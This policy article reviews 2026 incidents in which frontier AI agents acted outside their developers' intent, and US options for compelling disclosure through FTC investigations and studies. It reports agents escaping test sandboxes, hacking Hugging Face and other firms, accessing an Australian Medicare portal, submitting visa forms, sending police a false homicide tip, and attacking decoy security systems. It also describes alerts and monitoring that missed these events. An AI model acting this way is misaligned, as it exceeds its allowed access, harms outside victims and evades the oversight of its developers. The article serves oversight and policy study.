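# Compelled Disclosure of Capabilities and Incidents by Frontier AI Developers

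## How governments learned of the 2026 AI incidents

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and Meta are also frontier developers. Laws aimed at these companies usually identify them by their revenue and by how much computation they use for training. In 2026 several of their models acted on outsiders' systems in ways that nobody at the companies had intended. The models broke into other firms' computers, read files on a government health portal, filed visa applications and sent the police a made-up tip about a murder. The governments concerned mostly found out because a company chose to tell them, sometimes months afterwards. The policy questions are whether governments should keep relying on voluntary disclosure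 or compel it, and whether compulsion should apply to the whole sector or only to a company already under suspicion.

Most of these events happened while the companies were training or testing their models. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, under stated conditions. One common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. ExploitGym, the test behind the largest incident of the year, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Developers run such tests with some of the public product's safeguards switched off, because they learn little about what a model can do if it refuses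 the task. To keep the tests safe, they run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection or only a tightly controlled one. If the sandbox fails, an agent with hacking skills and an instruction to attack something can reach real targets.

### Who can see a failure

The transcript of what an agent did in a sandbox is stored on the developer's computers, and often the model exists only there too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release and that only a small number of its staff used. A breached organisation sees at most some odd traffic or a suspicious login, and cannot easily tell that an AI agent was behind it, let alone whose. It may see nothing. Anthropic's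 *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that when the company contacted three organisations its models had breached, the two it could reach at first had not noticed.

Outside investigators start with none of this material. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, a thorough inquiry into such an event would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A government agency would need to do much the same.

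The developer is not always the first to discover an incident, though. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and announced it three days before alerts led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw a Claude model misbehave in one of its own exercises. The research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The article says only that the agents were presumably linked to OpenAI, and outsiders can establish little more without the transcripts.

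### The events and their dates

Four dates matter for each event: when it happened, when the developer noticed, when the developer told victims or authorities, and when the public learned. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and those for the three breached organisations come from Anthropic's July post. For the homicide tip, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* covers a statement in which the police passed on what Anthropic had told them. The dates for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, are better documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges that correspondence chronologically.

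| Event | Happened | Developer noticed | Developer told victims or authorities | Public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, from the prime minister |
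| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Earliest in April 2026; other dates unknown | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three; the third later) | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic model breaches a fourth organisation | January 2026 | August | Unknown | September, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | 19 in August (year disputed), one in May | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October, from Anthropic (agency unnamed) and the press |
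| Anthropic model sends false homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October, from Philadelphia police |
| Claude model misbehaves in UK government test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August, from the UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; European Commission has a report | By 7 September; first source unknown |
| Meta model hacks a company in a safety test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
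| Google case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic took about thirteen months to notice the 19 visa forms filed in August if the year was 2025, but two months at most if it was 2026. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the partisan American site PJ Media, reports that a State Department official dated them to August 2025. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) gives the months of the filings without a year, and other coverage seems to place both months in 2026. All the forms were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

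The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is the only source for the Meta case, which it mentions in a single clause without giving a date or naming the victim. There is even less evidence for the Google case, and neither case can support an argument about delay.

### Slow detection and slow reporting

Detection delay is the time between an event and the developer's discovery of it. Reporting delay is the time between that discovery and when the developer tells victims or authorities. People who complain about late disclosure tend not to distinguish between the two delays, which need different remedies.

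The Philadelphia case most clearly shows the difference between delay in detecting an incident and delay in reporting it, because Anthropic gave the police a date for each step. While running a test on randomly selected websites, a model came to a page seeking information on an unsolved murder and submitted an invented sighting, which the site's spam filter caught. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, so detection accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the delay. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, as quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*.

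The breaches of the three organisations followed the same pattern. The earliest dates to April, so Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to discover it, and then three days to start telling the victims. Once Anthropic started reading through 141,006 test runs on 23 July, it needed only until the next day to identify all three incidents, six runs in total. The evidence had been in its files since the spring. Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and the outside firm running the tests could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly.

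According to SecurityWeek, the July scan missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. The batch included a break-in from January. Anthropic found the visa forms and the homicide tip later still, after widening its search from serious hacking to lesser misbehaviour on real websites.

OpenAI appears to have handled the Hugging Face break-in much faster. The first relevant alert came eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI took one more day to establish the connection and tell Hugging Face, and another to tell the public. The same technical report also describes earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.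 On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. These were separate episodes, so the 55 days between the first of them and 20 July are not a detection delay for the Hugging Face break-in, but people inside the company had seen the kinds of behaviour involved weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing these warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

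Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check on the company's account of what happened in May and June, or of who knew. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, is the main independent account, but its assignment covered only 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had set that limit, and Greenblatt (2026) likewise describes the week as the period OpenAI defined as in scope. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during that week. They state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they note.

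Slow reporting did real damage in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened, but waited at least 29 more days before telling anyone in Australia, which was over a third of the total delay. A legal deadline running from discovery would have made a difference there. It would have changed little in Philadelphia, where the developer did not know it had anything to report. Only a duty to monitor, or to search old records, would address that kind of delay. The long detection times should be interpreted with caution because most of these cases came from searches of past records that began in July 2026, and such searches find old events by design.

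### What the Australian hearing established

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public information. OpenAI said its review had found no sign of access to patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" to say so (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

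On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports his explanation that OpenAI had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it contacted the affected organisations. He said the response was not good enough and that the company had learned it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI knew in August and could name a victim, but chose to wait while it investigated.

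Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written to the agency. This admission probably matters more to the argument over compulsion than the apology does, because it comes from the company and means that, even for a government system, an inquiry that depended on a victim's complaint might never have begun. The hearing was also told that agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents acted outside their users' intentions. The incidents with public dates are therefore a small part of what OpenAI alone has found.

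Some of the delay came after OpenAI sent its warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted that the company had used a publicly available email address. The tabled correspondence shows that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email during a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours after it arrived, and that the prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. A duty to report is less useful when no specific government office is responsible for receiving reports.

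### How the news came out

Much of what governments learned in the second half of 2026 traces back to one victim, Hugging Face, which had good monitoring and was willing to publish. It announced its intrusion on 16 July and later released its own technical post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) covered at the end of the month. OpenAI's alerts of 19 July concerned its own network. OpenAI might have worked out the rest unaided, but it confirmed the link by comparing findings with Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Anthropic cited that disclosure as its reason for starting a review two days later, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its own past runs after the incident.

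Another victim, the Philadelphia police, also published its account before the developer did. Anthropic's report came out on 9 October and withheld the names of the organisations involved, at the request of some of them. The link between the visa forms and an agency came instead from a New York Times story and a State Department spokesman, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The White House responded the same day by demanding that companies disclose incidents immediately.

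The British government learned of one incident directly because it was running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model in the UK institute's exercise was deliberately given internet access and used it to take a series of unauthorised actions. OpenAI then described two incidents involving its own models, one in the institute's testing and one at Irregular, the outside firm that had also run Anthropic's three faulty tests. According to OpenAI's account of the Irregular case, quoted in Willison's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), a test environment was mistakenly open to the internet, a fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Almost the same thing had happened to Anthropic, but neither developer could have learned from its own transcripts alone that this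 kind of fault had affected both.

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News (*'Literally terrifying'*) that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening". The European Union already requires some incident reports by law, but the public there knows less about when incidents were reported than the public in Australia does. After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from the company but would not say when it arrived (Fortune, 2026).

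## Case investigations, sector-wide inquiries and standing reporting duties

A government can compel companies to disclose information in three ways. In a case investigation, an agency looks into whether particular companies broke the law. In a sector-wide inquiry, an agency requires several companies to answer the same questions so that it can understand an industry, even if it suspects none of them of wrongdoing. Under a standing reporting duty, companies must keep reporting certain facts or events without being asked.

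The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection and competition law, has experience with all three. Its staff investigate consumer protection cases with civil investigative demands (CIDs), which are subpoena-like orders for documents, written answers or testimony. It studies industries with orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which require companies to file special reports. It also receives filings under a few standing duties. For example, according to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, drug makers must send it certain agreements between brand-name and generic manufacturers within ten business days of signing them. The agency does not approve or reject these agreements.

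| | Case investigation (CID) | Sector-wide inquiry (6(b) order) | Standing reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible violation of the law | The agency's wish to understand an industry | An event or date named in the law |
| Who must answer | Suspected companies and others who hold evidence | The companies the agency selects | Every company that fits the legal definition |
| Breadth | Whatever bears on the possible violation | A company's organisation, business, conduct, practices and management | Only the facts the law lists |
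| Duration | Until the agency closes or wins the case | Usually one report, but the agency may order annual ones | As long as the law is in force |
| Enforcement | A court order, then contempt of court | A court order, and daily penalties after a 30-day grace period | Penalties set by the law |
| What the agency may publish | Usually little before it brings charges | Findings, with confidential data aggregated or anonymised | Depends on the law |

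In practice the three overlap. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and wait before closing. If either agency has concerns about the deal, it can send a "second request" for much more material, and the companies may not close until they have answered and a further waiting period has ended. This standing duty gives the agencies a little information about every large deal, which they use to decide which deals to investigate. A duty to report AI incidents could work the same way, with short reports from every developer and detailed demands to a few.

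Section 6(b) also comes close to creating a standing duty, because it lets the FTC require "annual or special" reports. The FTC has long used this power to collect yearly sales and advertising figures from the largest cigarette makers. It could probably order frontier developers to report on their capability evaluations every year without a new law. The power is less suited to incidents, because a 6(b) order normally gives a company weeks to respond, while the victim of a break-in needs to know within hours or days.

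The word "complaint" causes some confusion in arguments about when an agency should act, because it has two meanings. It can mean a grievance, such as an antitrust complaint that a member of the public files with the FTC, which may start a case investigation. It can also mean the formal charge that the commissioners may issue at the end of an investigation, once they have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. The FTC needs neither to send a CID or a 6(b) order. The formal charge matters more here, because a company answering a CID knows that its answers may support a charge against it and will answer with that in mind. But people who want regulators to wait for a complaint usually mean a grievance. For AI incidents, that could mean waiting indefinitely, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed.

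### How a 6(b) order works

The FTC has used 6(b) orders for three recent studies that involve AI, each of which began with a vote of its commissioners. In January 2024 it voted 3–0 to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to ask Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how their chatbots affect children and teenagers who use them as companions.

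On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced a study of personalised pricing, in which companies use what they know about a person to decide how much to charge or pay them. *FTC to probe airlines, gig worker firms over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists the nine recipients of the FTC's orders as JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador approved the study 2–0, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

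After the vote, the FTC serves an order on each company, and the deadline runs from the date of service. Recipients had 45 days to respond in both the 2024 partnership study and the 2026 pricing study. The FTC published a template of the 2026 order. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that, within 14 days, each company had to contact FTC staff to schedule a meeting, identify any questions it could not answer and say who held the missing information.

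Companies use that early contact to negotiate over scope, which is broad in the 2026 order. The order generally covers the period since January 2023, but goes back to January 2021 for research and testing projects. Its definition of a document includes chat messages, material on employees' own devices and content in tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company that still objects after negotiating may petition the Commission to limit or quash the order.

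The company then files its report, and one of its officials must swear to it. The order includes a warning of penalties for false reports as well as missing ones. This is a higher standard than applied to most of what governments learned about the 2026 incidents, which came from emails and blog posts that the companies wrote on their own terms. A company that misses the deadline first gets a notice of default. If it still does not file, the FTC can sue in federal court, and the company owes a penalty for each day after a 30-day grace period.

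The final step is an optional public report, in which the FTC may publish what it learns where that serves the public interest. The agency presents confidential submissions only in aggregate or anonymous form, and must give ten days' notice before disclosing anything a company has marked confidential. A 6(b) study of AI incidents could therefore reveal how often agents escape their sandboxes, but perhaps not which companies' agents escaped.

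The FTC needs no suspected violation to begin a study, but it can act on one that it finds, so answering a 6(b) order still carries legal risk for a frontier developer. The FTC can share confidential material with other enforcement agencies, and it said when it launched the 2024 partnership study that findings from such orders could inform its future actions. The National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* describes investigations and litigation as typically following a 6(b) report.

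The earlier studies also show that the FTC can ask AI companies about matters beyond prices and advertising. In 2024 it asked how the partnerships affected decisions about releasing new products, and what the companies had told other governments, including foreign ones, in related inquiries. In 2025 it asked how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment". So the FTC has already compelled several frontier developers to describe some of their testing before release, but only for consumer chatbots and mainly in relation to children. Anthropic did not receive the 2025 orders, and neither study covered hacking by AI agents. The same power seems to allow an order about capability evaluations and sandbox failures.

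### Why the FTC questions so few companies

Samples of five, seven and nine companies are small for a national agency, and the Paperwork Reduction Act is partly responsible. The Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies within twelve months. The agency has to publish its plan, take public comments for 60 days and then submit the questions to OMB, which has up to another 60 days to decide. An agency that skips this process cannot penalise anyone for refusing to answer.

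The FTC has obtained approval before, for a study of patent assertion entities, firms that buy patents and make money by enforcing them. It published the results in 2016. But an agency in a hurry has an obvious reason to stop at nine recipients. The number of recipients in the October 2026 study fits that explanation well but does not prove it. The five recipients in January 2024 are weaker evidence, because they were simply the parties to the three investments under study.

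The limit might not matter much at first for an inquiry into frontier developers, since the United States probably has fewer than ten of them. It would matter once the FTC wanted to include firms that run safety tests, cloud companies that rent out computing power or foreign developers with American users. OMB's regulations also presume that questions addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry go to at least ten recipients. The FTC could perhaps rebut that presumption by counting the recipients, but a developer could still use it to resist the inquiry. If the FTC did need approval, an office that answers to the president would decide whether an inquiry into politically favoured companies could go ahead.

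The choice of recipients matters more when the sample is small, as the FTC found with an earlier study of personalised pricing. In July 2024 it sent 6(b) orders to eight firms that sold pricing tools and advice, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, and announced the study as an inquiry into "pricing middlemen". When it launched the 2026 study, the FTC said the earlier one had looked only at these consultancies and had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". It sent the new orders to companies that set prices and workers' pay.

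The criticism was partly political. The FTC aimed it at the previous administration's approach, but the 2024 vote was unanimous, and Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote a concurring statement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC announces inquiry into surveillance pricing* quotes the statement, in which he called the use of personal data to set different prices "ancient and commonplace" in industries such as insurance. Still, the results give the criticism some support. In research summaries published in 2025, FTC staff warned that the tools "could create ripe opportunities" for deceptive advertising and other harmful practices, but the FTC had not asked any sellers what they actually did with them. The inquiry already had eight recipients, so the FTC could have added only one retailer before it needed OMB's approval.

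An AI inquiry could make the same mistake if it relied on outside evaluators. METR's researchers can describe the one week of agent activity they studied, but OpenAI knows who read the alerts in May and June. Some intermediaries, however, can see things that no single developer can. Irregular, for example, ran faulty tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents* reports that Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration for an incident in which one of Meta's models hacked another company. A regulator would want to question all three developers and Irregular, which would take up four of the nine places.

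### How a civil investigative demand works

FTC staff also typically need a resolution from the commissioners before they can issue a CID, according to the National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update*, but the commissioners may have approved it years earlier. In November 2023 the Commission approved a general resolution for non-public investigations of products and services that use AI, claim to be made with it or claim to detect it. Staff can rely on this resolution instead of seeking a new one for each AI case. The Commission still decides when CIDs are issued, according to the announcement as reproduced in the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. CoinGeek gives the resolution's term as ten years, so staff could still use it in 2026 unless the Commission has withdrawn it. OpenAI received a CID about its privacy and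 data security practices in July 2023, before the Commission approved this resolution.

Once it has that authority, the FTC serves the civil investigative demand (CID), which can require documents, physical objects, written answers to questions and oral testimony. The FTC can serve a CID on a company outside the United States. The U.S. Code requires a CID for testimony to state the date, time and place and name the investigator in charge. The FTC can also send a CID to someone it does not suspect, such as a supplier, a customer or an outside researcher who may hold evidence about somebody else.

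A recipient that objects to a CID can petition the full Commission, under whose authority it was issued, to limit or quash it. *The Federal Trade Commission's Enforcement Authority and Consumer Protection Priorities*, a compilation by Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025), includes an order denying such a petition from Leader Automotive Group, a car dealer.

If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the CID, and the company risks contempt if it disobeys the court. The FTC Act sets a daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order but not for ignoring a CID, so on paper a company that ignores a study faces a more automatic sanction than one that ignores an investigation into its own conduct. Refusing to answer a CID carries other risks, because the FTC can also bring charges against the company.

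The investigation can end without any action. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law, they can issue a formal complaint. The company may settle by signing a consent agreement, without admitting liability, and the FTC then takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the agreement final. If the company contests the charges, an administrative law judge hears the case. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the Commission, and the company can appeal an adverse final order to a federal appeals court. The FTC may also seek an injunction directly in federal court.

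FTC investigations are generally non-public until the Commission brings a complaint, although it may confirm that an investigation exists if the company has disclosed it or if the Commission decides that the public interest calls for it. If staff close the case, the documents ordinarily stay with the agency. This may be acceptable to a government that wants to punish a violation, but it should concern one that wants other developers to learn from a failed sandbox, because material that could explain the failure may never reach them.

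### The FTC's AI investigation of 2026

The FTC opened an investigation into AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). A day earlier, technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). A senior FTC official told Reuters that the probe was industry-wide and aimed to uncover dangers that the technology might pose to consumers. The Reuters report, carried by CNA as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, described the probe as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The official said Ferguson had been concerned about the companies even before the Hugging Face break-in, which made the matter more urgent.

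On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic CIDs of more than 50 pages each rather than 6(b) orders, although the official's account had sounded like a sector-wide inquiry. The official described an industry and a kind of danger, and accused nobody of a particular violation. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Her source said that the investigation focused on potential consumer protection violations and that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

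The demands for testimony came on 26 October. The FTC confirmed that it wanted Anthropic executives to testify and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but it did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony under a CID goes to the FTC's own investigators, so CBS News seems to have been mistaken when it wrote earlier that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. As of late October, the agency had not announced legal action against either company, named the Anthropic executives it wanted to hear from or set a public date for their testimony, according to Infobae.

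The FTC is therefore using case-specific demands to investigate the whole sector. Staff can press OpenAI on what happened to the alerts in May and June and put executives under oath, which would be awkward to do through a written survey. But only two developers are confirmed to have received document demands. Meta, whose model also hacked a company during a test, may or may not be among the unnamed recipients of later demands. Until the FTC asks every developer the same questions, it cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents than their competitors or merely looked harder and disclosed more.

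Companies have reason to notice that last possibility. Anthropic searched its old transcripts, published what it found and then received a CID and a demand for testimony. The demand arrived on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi wrote that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm a warning in the company's share prospectus that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. A company has an interest in describing itself as a target, and the FTC had good reason to start with the two developers that had reported the most serious incidents. But an agency that chooses its targets one at a time will have trouble showing that it chose them fairly. Sending the same questions to every recipient in a 6(b) study would reduce suspicion of unfairness, though the FTC would still choose the recipients. A standing duty would reduce it further,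 because the law would define who had to report.

The plan to question METR raises a different problem. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR alongside the two developers in its headline, but METR is a nonprofit that examined incidents on the developers' behalf. The FTC Act defines a corporation as one organised to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members, so it is easier to see METR as a witness than as a defendant. Its evidence would be valuable, but developers let METR's staff read their transcripts voluntarily, and they may become less willing if everything an evaluator sees can end up in a government case file. A regulator with its own right to the transcripts would not need to risk that arrangement.

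The Paperwork Reduction Act may also have made CIDs more attractive to the FTC. The Act exempts investigations of specific companies and has a separate exemption for CIDs. But it covers general investigations of an entire industry, so a recipient could cite the FTC's use of "industry-wide" to argue that the Act applies if the same demand eventually went to ten or more companies. That argument would probably be weaker against a CID than against a 6(b) order.

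Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for artificial intelligence). Five days before the CIDs went out, the task force announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. That demand resembles a standing reporting duty, but a task force announcement is a much weaker legal basis than a statute.

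### How far consumer law reaches into the laboratory

The FTC chose an instrument that depends on consumer law, so its reach depends largely on what counts as an "unfair or deceptive" practice. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so that model had no customers to mislead.

The FTC defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. An escape from a sandbox does not mislead anyone by itself, so the FTC would have to connect it to something the company told the public, such as a claim that it tests its models securely or keeps people's data safe. This would explain why the CIDs cover marketing materials and privacy policies as well as incident records. A developer that advertised its careful testing while its staff knew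 of repeated escapes could face a deception case if the advertising mattered to people deciding whether to use its products. A company that had made no such claims would be safer, so the law the government is relying on for disclosure gives developers a reason to say less publicly.

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Hugging Face's users could not have protected themselves against an attack on its servers. Substantial injury is harder to show, because the known victims were mostly companies and public bodies, and several incidents, such as the false homicide tip and the incomplete visa forms, did little harm. The FTC could reply that likely injury is enough, and that an agent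 with hacking skills and access to other people's systems makes injury likely.

The developers would also point to the benefits of testing, since capability evaluations show which models are too dangerous to release. That argument defends testing in general better than it defends the practices that failed. The FTC could say that it accepts hacking exercises and objects only to running them in a sandbox that leaks while nobody reads the transcripts. As Mint notes, the FTC has used its powers over unfair and deceptive practices against companies that failed to protect consumers' data. Those cases are similar, but the data usually belonged to the company's own customers, whereas here the injured people might have no relationship with the developer.

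Ferguson has already addressed whether the developer or the agent is responsible, and he rejects the idea that agents simply "break loose". In September he suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable for the harm if the tests lead to real hacks. Infobae reports his view that the logs showed systems following the instructions they had received. A company might still argue that it engaged in no practice because nobody had told the model to do what it did. Ferguson's view fits a hacking exercise that reached a real target better than the Medicare case, in which OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. But even in the Medicare case, the company chose to run the agent with internet access, and that choice can count as a practice.

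The FTC Act covers practices involving foreign commerce if they cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involve material conduct there. OpenAI is an American company, so the FTC could plausibly investigate the breach of an Australian government portal.

The FTC does not need to win any of these arguments before it sends a CID. It can investigate a possible violation before determining whether the law covers the conduct, although a court may narrow an overly broad demand. A company might also object that the 2023 resolution covers "products and services", and that an internal research model is neither. The FTC could answer that developers use such models to build and test the products they sell.

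On the day the FTC sent its CIDs, state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* puts their number at eight. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The states have filed a formal complaint, a stage the FTC had not reached. Their case is easier to pursue because it concerns a released product, ordinary consumers and statements by the company, and it raises few of the difficulties that an unreleased model does. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over many documents about ChatGPT, but it will produce nothing comparable about Google or Anthropic, and internal hacking tests may have no bearing on the claims.

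Al Bayan's *دعوى أمريكية لكبح جماح الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that a group of American nonprofits has sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a court to stop the development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the escapes from test environments and warnings by the companies' own leaders. If a court accepted that building a dangerous model can be an unfair practice, consumer law would cover much of the companies' internal development work. But the remedy they seek is extraordinary, and a court could refuse it without saying much about how far an agency may investigate.

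Even a broad reading of "unfair" leaves a gap for capabilities. Suppose a developer finds in a secure test that its new model can break into well-defended networks, but it has not released the model, deceived the public or injured anyone. A government would have good reason to want that result, but there is hardly a violation for the FTC to investigate with a CID. The FTC could request the result through a 6(b) order, because it may inquire into a company's "conduct" and "practices" without a law enforcement purpose. However, it would need to know that such tests existed and what to ask about them, and it would get the answer some weeks after sending the order.

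## What a duty to disclose capabilities would cover

Capability disclosure means telling someone outside the company, usually a government, what a model can do. Most of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, but some comes from experts who try out the model and from the work it does for the developer's own staff. For example, a developer discloses a capability when it reports that its new model broke into a well-defended server in a test. Capability disclosure is separate from disclosure of training inputs, such as the amount of computation used; safeguards, such as the rate at which the model refuses hacking requests; and incidents, such as a break-in at a real company.

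Developers tend to publish results about a model's capabilities together with results about its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post of 1 September about a model the company was about to release, reports that Astra built a working attack on a hardened web browser. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking. The refusal rate measures only how well one safeguard works, so a government that received only that figure would not know how much damage a user could do after getting past the refusals.

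In the same post, OpenAI reports that it gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoys nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach. Strictly speaking, these figures measure a propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being told to, rather than a capability. A regulator should ask about both, because the Hugging Face break-in required agents that were both able and inclined to hack.

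### What an order could demand

A duty to disclose capabilities would most obviously cover evaluation results and the conditions under which the company obtained them. It could also cover what the company concluded from those results. Frontier developers publish frameworks that name levels of capability at which they promise stronger precautions. For example, the upper two levels for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are High and Critical. A judgment that a model has reached a level draws on many tests and on expert opinion, so it is more informative to a government than any single score. But each company sets its own thresholds, and one company's "critical" may not match another's, so a regulator would also need the evidence behind the judgment.

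An order should also cover models that the company uses only internally. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity was one of these, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune. A duty that began when a company released a model would never have applied to it.

The hardest item to specify is evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. Governments want it because faster research would make every other capability arrive sooner. In June 2026 METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. But a developer could truthfully say that its model had not reached full automation even while agents were doing half of its engineering. An order could instead require developers to report which research tasks agents complete without help, how often staff have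 to step in, and how long the same work takes with and without the model. Companies would regard the answers as commercially sensitive, and would mostly be assessing themselves.

### One model, three scores

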